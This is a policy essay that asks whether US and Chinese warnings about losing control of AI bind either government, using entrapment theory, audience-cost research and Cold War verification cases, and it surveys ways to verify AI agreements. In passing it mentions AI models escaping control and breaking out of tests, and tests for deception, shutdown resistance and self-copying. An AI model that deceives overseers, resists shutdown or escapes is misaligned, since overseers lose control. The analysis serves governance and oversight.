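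The strongest proposal for closing that gap came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* asks which model behavior counts as serious loss of control (严重失控) and says both countries need to know immediately when a model escapes. It calls for rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also says the system cannot rest on verbal promises. The post cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations and was written in Chinese for a Chinese platform.

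If Chinese negotiators formally proposed this, it would be the best evidence of concern to come out of the talks, because it would oblige Beijing to report its own companies' failures. Nothing public shows that they have. The account isn't the government, and asking for strict reporting is easy while most of the known escapes involve American models. The post also calls for including more countries in the discussion, a standing Chinese request that fits the leadership reading.

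Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Abiri wants the next talks to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a start, but the governments could compare methods without requiring any company to use them.

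## Can insincere warnings still constrain a government?

A warning can constrain a government that never believed it if people the government depends on can hold it to its words. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment. So far, neither Washington nor Beijing appears trapped by its warnings about losing control of AI, although Chinese officials have at least copied the wording into official plans.

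### How old speeches enlarged Europe

After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and some of their neighbors asked to join the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Of the twelve members, only Germany, Denmark and Britain supported admitting them. Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, calls these three governments "drivers" and the reluctant ones "brakemen". Germany sold far more to the region than any other member. Britain's Conservative government seems to have hoped that enlargement would make the Community looser. Among the brakemen, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland expected to lose farm and regional subsidies to the newcomers, and France feared that Germany would gain influence.

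The member states reluctant to enlarge the European Community would have preferred to stop at association agreements. The first of these, concluded in December 1991, opened up trade except in sectors where the applicants could compete, such as farming, textiles and steel, and later ones did the same. None gave the applicants a vote. The applicants could not force the Community to offer more. It accounted for 40% to 65% of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' trade.

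But Western leaders had been making promises for decades. The Community's founding treaty let "any European state" apply, and its leaders had regularly regretted the division of the continent. These statements committed them to little as long as Moscow kept the eastern countries out. After 1989, Czech president Václav Havel, Hungarian ministers and the Community's own Commission quoted the statements back to them. "We can't say in one breath that they are part of Europe," Margaret Thatcher said in 1990, and in the next that the club is too exclusive to admit them. Governments that opposed enlargement could not reject the idea of a united Europe without admitting that their earlier speeches had been hypocritical, and nobody could plausibly question Havel's democratic credentials.

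So they gave way in small steps, most of which required no sacrifice at the time. President François Mitterrand felt morally awkward about resisting, according to an adviser's memoirs that Schimmelfennig cites. In 1991 France signed treaties supporting Polish, Hungarian and Czechoslovak membership. Hungary's prime minister then announced that he had confidence in "the French President's word", which made it harder for France to back out. In 1993 the Community's leaders agreed that the associated countries would become members, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

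The states that had opposed EU enlargement hadn't changed their minds, but they stopped objecting to it and fought over trade concessions and budgets instead. Schimmelfennig admits he has no direct evidence that they were worried about their credibility, so his argument depends on how poorly bargaining power explains the result.

*Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (Krebs and Jackson, 2007) describes a harsher version, in which speakers coerce their opponents by leaving them nothing acceptable to say in public. Its test case is Israel's Druze, an Arab minority whose men serve in the army and who cited that service to demand equal treatment. Krebs and Jackson advise scholars to stop asking about motives, which nobody can establish, and to study what people say, where and to whom. On this view, whether Xi believed his Shanghai line about forestalling loss of control matters less than whether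 anyone can hold him to it.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act is the best-known case of critics using a government's own words against it. The Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed it in August 1975. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and in return they agreed to language on human rights, including freedom of thought and conscience. The Act was not legally binding, and Soviet leaders did not expect it to change how they governed.

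Soviet newspapers printed the text of the Final Act, so citizens could read what their government had signed. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report violations. In January 1977, Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. Havel was one of its first spokesmen, and much later he also quoted Western European governments' own words back to them. The governments that signed the Final Act had also agreed to follow-up conferences, where Western diplomats could raise the dissidents' reports.

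The Soviet government first responded by arresting the people who quoted the Helsinki Accords. Orlov was sentenced to seven years in a labor camp, and by 1982 the Moscow group had disbanded. Historians still argue about how much the accords contributed to the changes of the late 1980s. They constrained the Soviet government slowly, if at all.

### What does it cost to break a promise?

Leaders may also keep their word because their own public would punish them for breaking it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost, and in Fearon's model it lets a leader tie his hands. Audience costs are difficult to observe because leaders who expect to be punished will avoid making empty threats.

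Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured how the public reacts to broken threats in an experiment on more than a thousand American adults. They read about a country that invaded its neighbor. Some read that the US president stayed out, others that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. America stayed out in both stories, so any difference in opinion came from the broken threat. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the threat. It was 32 points higher if the president had sent troops, lost some of them and then backed down.

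Later researchers questioned how much audience costs matter outside a survey. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) objected that Tomz had not compared the cost of backing down with the political cost of going to war, so a leader might still prefer to break his word. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement.

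*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) tested the second point with trade agreements. People without a view on trade barriers reacted strongly when they learned that a policy broke an agreement, while those who already had a view reacted only mildly. If AI is similar, a broken safety promise would do more damage while the public is undecided than after the subject has become partisan.

Chinese leaders face some audience costs too. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three rounds. In the first two, they repeated Tomz's experiment, and an empty verbal threat raised disapproval of the government by 12 points. But disapproval did not rise steadily with escalation, as it had in America. Respondents seem to have given their government some credit for showing strength.

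The third round, with 2,114 people, is closer to an AI pledge because it involved a promise to cooperate. In its scenarios, China either stayed out of a UN peacekeeping mission, promised troops and didn't send them, or sent them and withdrew early. Disapproval was 7 points higher for the empty promise than for staying out, and 10 points higher for the early withdrawal. Most of those who disapproved of China's backing down said they were worried about its international reputation.

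Beijing can reduce public disapproval when it doesn't follow through on a warning. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) found in two other survey experiments that Chinese citizens disapproved when the government failed to act on an explicit threat, but approved of vague threats that led to nothing. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) found that leaders could probably calm public anger in a crisis with Japan by, among other things, stressing the economic costs of war. *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing* (Pan, Shao and Xu) found that state television news segments on issues where the government had reversed itself moved viewers toward the new position.

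None of these experiments was about AI. Truex (2025) warns in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* that Chinese survey respondents probably exaggerate their support for the government. The respondents in Li and Chen's first two rounds were also younger, better educated and more urban than China's population as a whole.

In 2007 Kevin Rudd, soon to be Australia's prime minister, called climate change the "great moral challenge of our generation" and urged the country to adopt emissions trading. Parliament blocked the scheme, and he postponed it in 2010. He lost office within months, and Widmaier and Grube think the postponement contributed. But his downfall did not produce the scheme, so even a large audience cost may not deliver the policy.

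### Talk as a substitute for action

A rival theory holds that empty words usually make it easier to do nothing. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, argues that organizations face demands they can't all meet, so they satisfy some people with talk, others with decisions and others with what they produce. This inconsistency helps them win support from every side. Krasner, in *Sovereignty*, applies a similar idea to states, using the term "organized hypocrisy" for long-standing norms that governments often violate. On this theory, a government could satisfy scientists with a speech about runaway AI while letting companies do as they like, and the speech would reduce the pressure to do anything more.

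The best-known data come from human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, compared governments' treaty commitments with their records of repression from 1976 to 1999. Ratifying a treaty did not by itself improve treatment, and repression sometimes got worse afterwards. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises" because governments often ratified as "window dressing" and could use the treaty to deflect criticism. The results could also have arisen because monitors became stricter over the years, making later records look worse, or because some governments signed just as they were becoming more repressive.

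However, the same study found that governments treated people better where citizens had more links to international civil society, such as human rights groups. Those groups drew on the legitimacy that the treaties had helped create. So an empty promise can shield a government from criticism or help critics put pressure on it, depending largely on whether critics are in a position to use the promise.

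### When do words bind?

These cases suggest four conditions for entrapment. The government and its critics must share an audience whose opinion the government values, as France valued its standing in Europe. The promise must be precise enough to show when the government has broken it. Critics must be free to quote it, and officials' careers must depend on keeping it, or at least on not being caught breaking it.

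The conditions work together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 5 points by keeping a safety promise and 40 by being caught breaking it before an audience that mattered. There is an 80% chance that the promise is precise enough to prove a breach, a 50% chance that a critic can say so publicly, and a 50% chance that the listeners have any influence over officials' careers. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of punishment and an expected loss of 8 points, so the government keeps its promise. If the promise is so vague that the first chance falls to 10%, the expected loss is only 1 point and the government breaks it. It would break it even if critics were certain to be able to speak and listeners were certain to have influence, because the expected loss would still be only 4 points.

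A warning is also more likely to constrain a government that has no competing principle to cite. The European governments that resisted enlargement argued that it would delay closer integration, but this argument carried little weight against Germany, which wanted both enlargement and integration.

### Washington: free critics and a new speaker

Biden's warning met some of these conditions. His order set a numerical threshold and specified what companies had to report, and American critics could quote it freely. It still gave almost no protection after the change of administration in 2025, because entrapment works on a speaker who wants to stay in good standing with his audience, and both the speaker and the audience had changed. Trump had never made the promise, and his party had campaigned against it, so nobody could accuse him of inconsistency for revoking it. His supporters would have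 been more likely to complain if he had kept it.

Trump can be held to his own words. After an accident, a journalist could quote his description of the September 2026 accord with AI companies as "morally binding", or the pledge on military AI that Bessent reported. But the accord is voluntary and the pledge is loose, so the administration could easily answer the criticism.

Some of Biden's language survives in California's SB 53. The law hasn't constrained the federal government, which is trying to override state AI laws, but it requires companies to follow rules that resemble the warning Trump abandoned.

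### Beijing: few critics, many readers

Xi can't blame a predecessor for his warnings. Officials throughout the Party also study his speeches for guidance, which gives him an audience that no American president has.

The other conditions are weaker. Xi's call to "constantly refine measures" sets no standard that anyone could fail. The Party's formula also gives development equal weight, which provides a ready excuse. Public critics are weaker still. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum 2010) argues that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public can't reliably learn whether a policy has failed. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) shows that China's leaders can also choose whether to allow or stop nationalist protests during foreign crises. That gives them some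 control over their own audience costs, and they would have the same choice about public anger over AI.

Pressure inside the state may be more effective. The experiment in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third responded, and the share rose considerably when the writer threatened to report the county to higher officials. A safety researcher who cites Xi's line in a budget request is making a gentler version of the same threat, and doing so is fairly safe because the words are Xi's.

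Agencies have already used some of these phrases, TC260 in its safety framework and the commerce ministry in its case for export controls. The ministry may have wanted the licensing power more than the safety, but arguments made for self-interested reasons can still have an effect. Britain had its own reasons for supporting EU enlargement, and the applicants were still admitted.

China's warnings have produced more plans than staffed positions. CnAISDA had no staff of its own in 2025, and no senior Chinese official is known to have lost a job over an AI system that escaped control. But a provincial governor who misses the AI+ plan's adoption target has to explain the failure to superiors. Career incentives in China may therefore pressure officials to spread AI faster.

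### Has anyone quoted the warnings back?

People have quoted both governments' words, but with little visible effect. MIRI collects Chinese statements mainly to persuade others that Beijing might cooperate, not to embarrass Beijing. China Media Project tries to expose the gap between China's safety language and how its chatbots behave, but there is no sign that the project's jailbreak tests changed Chinese policy. In Washington, Senator Warner compared Trump's June 2026 order with Biden's proposals, but Trump's officials seem to have moved toward testing because models had learned to hack, not because anyone reminded them of what Biden had said.

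The new US–China dialogue would be a natural place to try holding each government to its warnings. An American negotiator could read out Xi's Shanghai statement and ask which measures China had refined since July. But Xi's officials could answer by quoting Trump, who had mocked the same fear at the United Nations, whereas the brakemen had no such answer to Havel. A Chinese negotiator who asked about American models that had broken out of their tests would also have trouble, as long as Beijing makes it easy to publish model weights that nobody can withdraw.

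The other members of WAICO are the governments best placed to hold China to its word, because China wants their support and they are free to complain. But they are unlikely to ask about loss of control. They care more about Xi's promises of training places and weather warnings, and anyone can check whether he has kept those. If China's bid for leadership does constrain it, it will probably do so by pushing China to share AI.

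## Which signals have been reliable in past arms control?

In three Cold War cases where the facts later became known, outsiders could learn almost nothing about a government's sincerity from its signature on a treaty, but they learned more when it let foreigners check what it was doing. The cases are President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet biological weapons program that grew after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing in 1985.

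### Nixon gives up germ weapons

Nixon (1969) announced his decision on November 25 in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. The order behind the speech, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced all methods of biological warfare, lethal or not. It limited future work to defense and required the defense secretary to recommend what to do with the existing stocks, which the United States destroyed over the next few years.

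Nixon gave up all biological weapons, but they had limited value to him. They are slow and hard to aim, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so even a cynical president might have made the announcement. The order still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defense required it, and an outsider would have struggled to tell that research from weapons work.

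Soviet officials seem not to have believed him. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas studied the Soviet program for more than a decade and interviewed some of its former leaders. They found that Soviet officials appeared to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). The United States had also undercut its own promise with disinformation suggesting that it still had an offensive program. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the disinformation did not influence Moscow's decision to violate the treaty (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

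The United States has largely kept its promise. Leitenberg found that Soviet intelligence never located an American offensive program between 1971 and 1992, which is better evidence than any assurance from Washington because it comes from an adversary's search. The best-known breach was small. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept some shellfish toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed.

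### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's draft of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on April 10, 1972, a little over three months after its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive biological weapons program.

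A government that planned to cheat could sign the treaty without giving anything up, because no inspectors would check whether it complied. The United States accepted the same text and kept its promise, so neither signing nor accepting the lack of inspections distinguished the honest government from the dishonest one.

For years, Western governments had little evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program. They grew suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979 and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The decisive evidence came from the director of one of the program's main institutes, who defected in October 1989, more than seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and from a more senior official who defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin then confirmed the program to American officials, though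 Russia later resumed denying it.

Historians now know that the orders came from the top of the Party and the military's General Staff, according to an article from NDU Press (2016), the US National Defense University's publisher. But many of the details come from scientists who learned them from military colleagues, so the evidence that the Soviet Union cheated is stronger than the evidence of why it did.

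### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan administration officials replied that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small ones (Von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019, *Citizen Scientist*). The first point was reasonable, since the last known Soviet test had taken place on July 25 (Los Angeles Times, *A-Test Not Part of Series*). The pause was also easy to reverse. Western diplomats later estimated that Soviet scientists would need only a week to prepare a new test (NZPA-Reuter, *Soviet N-test ‘ready in week’*).

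Washington took more interest when Gorbachev offered inspections. In December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the testing pause. Time, which had called the pause "rather self-serving", reported that the offer persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal to talk about a test ban. Soviet leaders had resisted inspections for decades. In the early 1960s a proposed ban on underground tests had failed partly because President Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three.

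In July 1986, American seismologists funded by private foundations began setting up instruments around the main Soviet test site. Such instruments detect the shaking from underground explosions, but a country might hide a small test behind a distant earthquake. Because the earthquake's signal fades at higher frequencies, seismologists can filter out the low frequencies and check for an explosion's signal. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that Norwegian instruments had already recorded a Soviet test of only half a kiloton behind an earthquake in 1979.

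The House of Representatives voted that August to stop most American tests for a year if the Soviet pause continued, but the measure did not become law, and Reagan never joined the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost nineteen months and more than twenty American tests. It told the American monitors to switch off their equipment for at least three days around the first explosion, according to *Soviets to resume N-testing*, a newspaper report from the time.

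Soviet archives show that the leadership wanted both publicity and a test ban. On July 9, 1986, the day the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, the Central Committee backed the monitoring stations and ordered the propaganda department to promote them (*CPSU CC Resolution* (1986)). In a secret memo that December, seven senior officials proposed resuming testing (the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986)). They wrote that the pause had been of "great importance in political terms" but that continuing it "might cause harm to our security". They also timed the announcement to suit the Western news cycle.

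Some American analysts had guessed much of this. In August 1986 FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign media, judged that Gorbachev was appealing mainly to Reagan's Western critics. But it also noticed his unusual efforts to justify the pause to Soviet viewers, which suggested pressure at home. Gorbachev did face such pressure. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged the monitoring, told Frank von Hippel that Politburo hardliners had strongly opposed it and that Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project. Velikhov said he answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is secondhand and hard to reconcile with the resolution, which approved the stations.

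Gorbachev sought a propaganda victory and accepted some risk to Soviet security to get it. The seismometers showed whether the Soviet Union was secretly testing. That was more useful to know than his motives, which seismometers could not reveal.

### How far do the lessons carry over?

Accepting outside monitoring is an informative signal because it hurts a cheating government more than an honest one. A country that has stopped nuclear testing loses some secrecy by admitting seismologists, while one that is still testing gets caught. Giving up something valuable also helps, but other countries may not be able to confirm it. When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, rival governments could not see that he had given up the whole program, so they kept suspecting him. Opposition at home also suggests that a concession is real, since officials rarely fight over giving up something unimportant.

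Openness about one weapon is poor evidence of openness about another. Gorbachev let Americans into Kazakhstan to monitor nuclear testing while the Soviet biological weapons program was still running. A government could likewise admit inspectors to one AI laboratory and hide its riskiest work elsewhere.

Three cases are too few to prove a general rule, and these three are famous because the truth came out. Governments that cheated without being caught are missing from the record, which may make outside checks look more reliable than they are. All three cases come from the same rivalry, and Gorbachev was an unusually open Soviet leader.

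AI is harder to monitor than nuclear tests and more closely resembles germ weapons. Training a model causes no seismic shock, and the same chips can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. A finished model is even easier to hide than germs because it fits on a few drives. The closest precedent is therefore germ weapons control, where cheating succeeded for years. One encouraging difference is that a government that secretly kept an uncontrollable model would endanger itself, whereas one that secretly made anthrax gained a weapon. A government might still cheat to save time, or because it didn't believe the model was dangerous.

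### Six acts that would say more than a speech

The US or Chinese government could require developers to test whether a model deceives its overseers, resists shutdown or copies itself, and forbid release until it passes. This would suggest that the government's warnings are sincere, since such tests serve few other goals. But a government could fake this signal by setting tests that every model passes or by letting companies choose the tests. The signal would be more convincing if regulators published the failures.

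**Delaying a national champion's model** would count strongly against the development-first reading, but only if loss of control was the real reason. Beijing held up Baidu's chatbot largely over forbidden content, and Washington forced Anthropic's models offline over foreign access. A government might also use safety as an excuse to hold back a product that wasn't ready or to punish a company for disloyalty. The delay would be better evidence if officials described the behavior they had found and allowed the release once the company fixed it.

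If China withheld the weights of models above a danger threshold, that would favor the reading that its warnings reflect real concern over both of the other readings, because open models attract users abroad and help Chinese companies grow. The same rule would be weaker evidence from the US, since the leading American developers already keep their best models closed. The easiest way to fake this signal is to set the threshold above every existing model. A government could also take credit when a company closes a model for commercial reasons.

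**Disclosing one's own serious incident.** In 1987 Velikhov took American visitors to a large radar in Siberia that Washington said violated a 1972 treaty on missile defense. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began tearing the radar down. The admission was embarrassing, but the Americans already knew about the radar. A government that used the new US–China incident channel, for example, to report an AI escape nobody else had noticed would provide better evidence of concern. But it could still fake candor by reporting a minor incident and hiding a worse one.

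**Multi-year funding for a testing body.** This is the weakest of the six signals, because a government seeking leadership would also want a respected institute. It could spend the money on testing its rival's models, or on testing only for misuse. The funding would be clearer evidence of concern if it paid for loss-of-control tests of the country's own models and the testers had a legal right to publish their results.

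**Admitting foreign inspectors** comes closest to the seismometers in Kazakhstan. It would count against the development-first reading, because inspectors might learn trade secrets, and it would support the concern reading if they could look for dangerous training or untested models. But Gorbachev's publicity campaign shows that a government can also invite inspectors to impress foreigners. A government that was cheating would show them a site with no prohibited work, or send them away on the days when that work took place.

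### What outsiders could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into AI chips. Two use outside devices that would intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies. These three need little preparation, and defectors did expose the Soviet germ program, but only after many years. The chip and device methods still need substantial research before they could stop a determined cheat from getting around them.

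A rule on testing is hard to verify because inspectors must know that the model a company tested is the one it released. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers declare their models, data and code in a form that protects secrets, so that inspectors can confirm how a model was made and run the required tests on it. Even then, inspectors could verify a test score without knowing whether the test measured the right danger.

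Inspectors also need to find the computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into watching known data centers, tracking new chips and finding hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power. Satellites reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Running nonstop, a site that size would reach the computing threshold in Biden's reporting rule in under ten months. A patient government could therefore train a model above that threshold in a building satellites might miss.

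Public records leave gaps as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Tracking new chips is more promising because few companies make them.

A newer method checks where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted computers nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies this technique as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. Timing can show that a chip hasn't left the country, but not what it is computing.

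| Act | What outsiders can check now | What they can't reliably check yet |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release | The rule and any published results; anyone can retest an open model | Whether a closed model is the one the company tested |
| Delaying a champion's model | The release date | The real reason, and whether the company uses the model internally |
| Withholding open weights | Whether the weights are public | Whether favored customers or the military received private copies |
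| Disclosing an incident | Whether the victim confirms it | Incidents that nobody reports |
| Multi-year funding | Published budgets and test reports | Secret spending and unpublished findings |
| Admitting foreign inspectors | Chips and power use at declared sites | Small hidden data centers, and exactly what the chips are computing |

Inspectors could start before better verification tools exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable today, although it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

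Either government could begin with a trial at a single data center. The Americans who monitored the Soviet test site quickly raised $1 million from foundations, and their seismologists were in Kazakhstan about two months after the agreement. An AI trial would be harder because a data center holds trade secrets and private data as well as military secrets. The hosts could reduce the risk of exposing them by choosing a site that runs only older models and letting visiting engineers practice checking its declared work against its power use.
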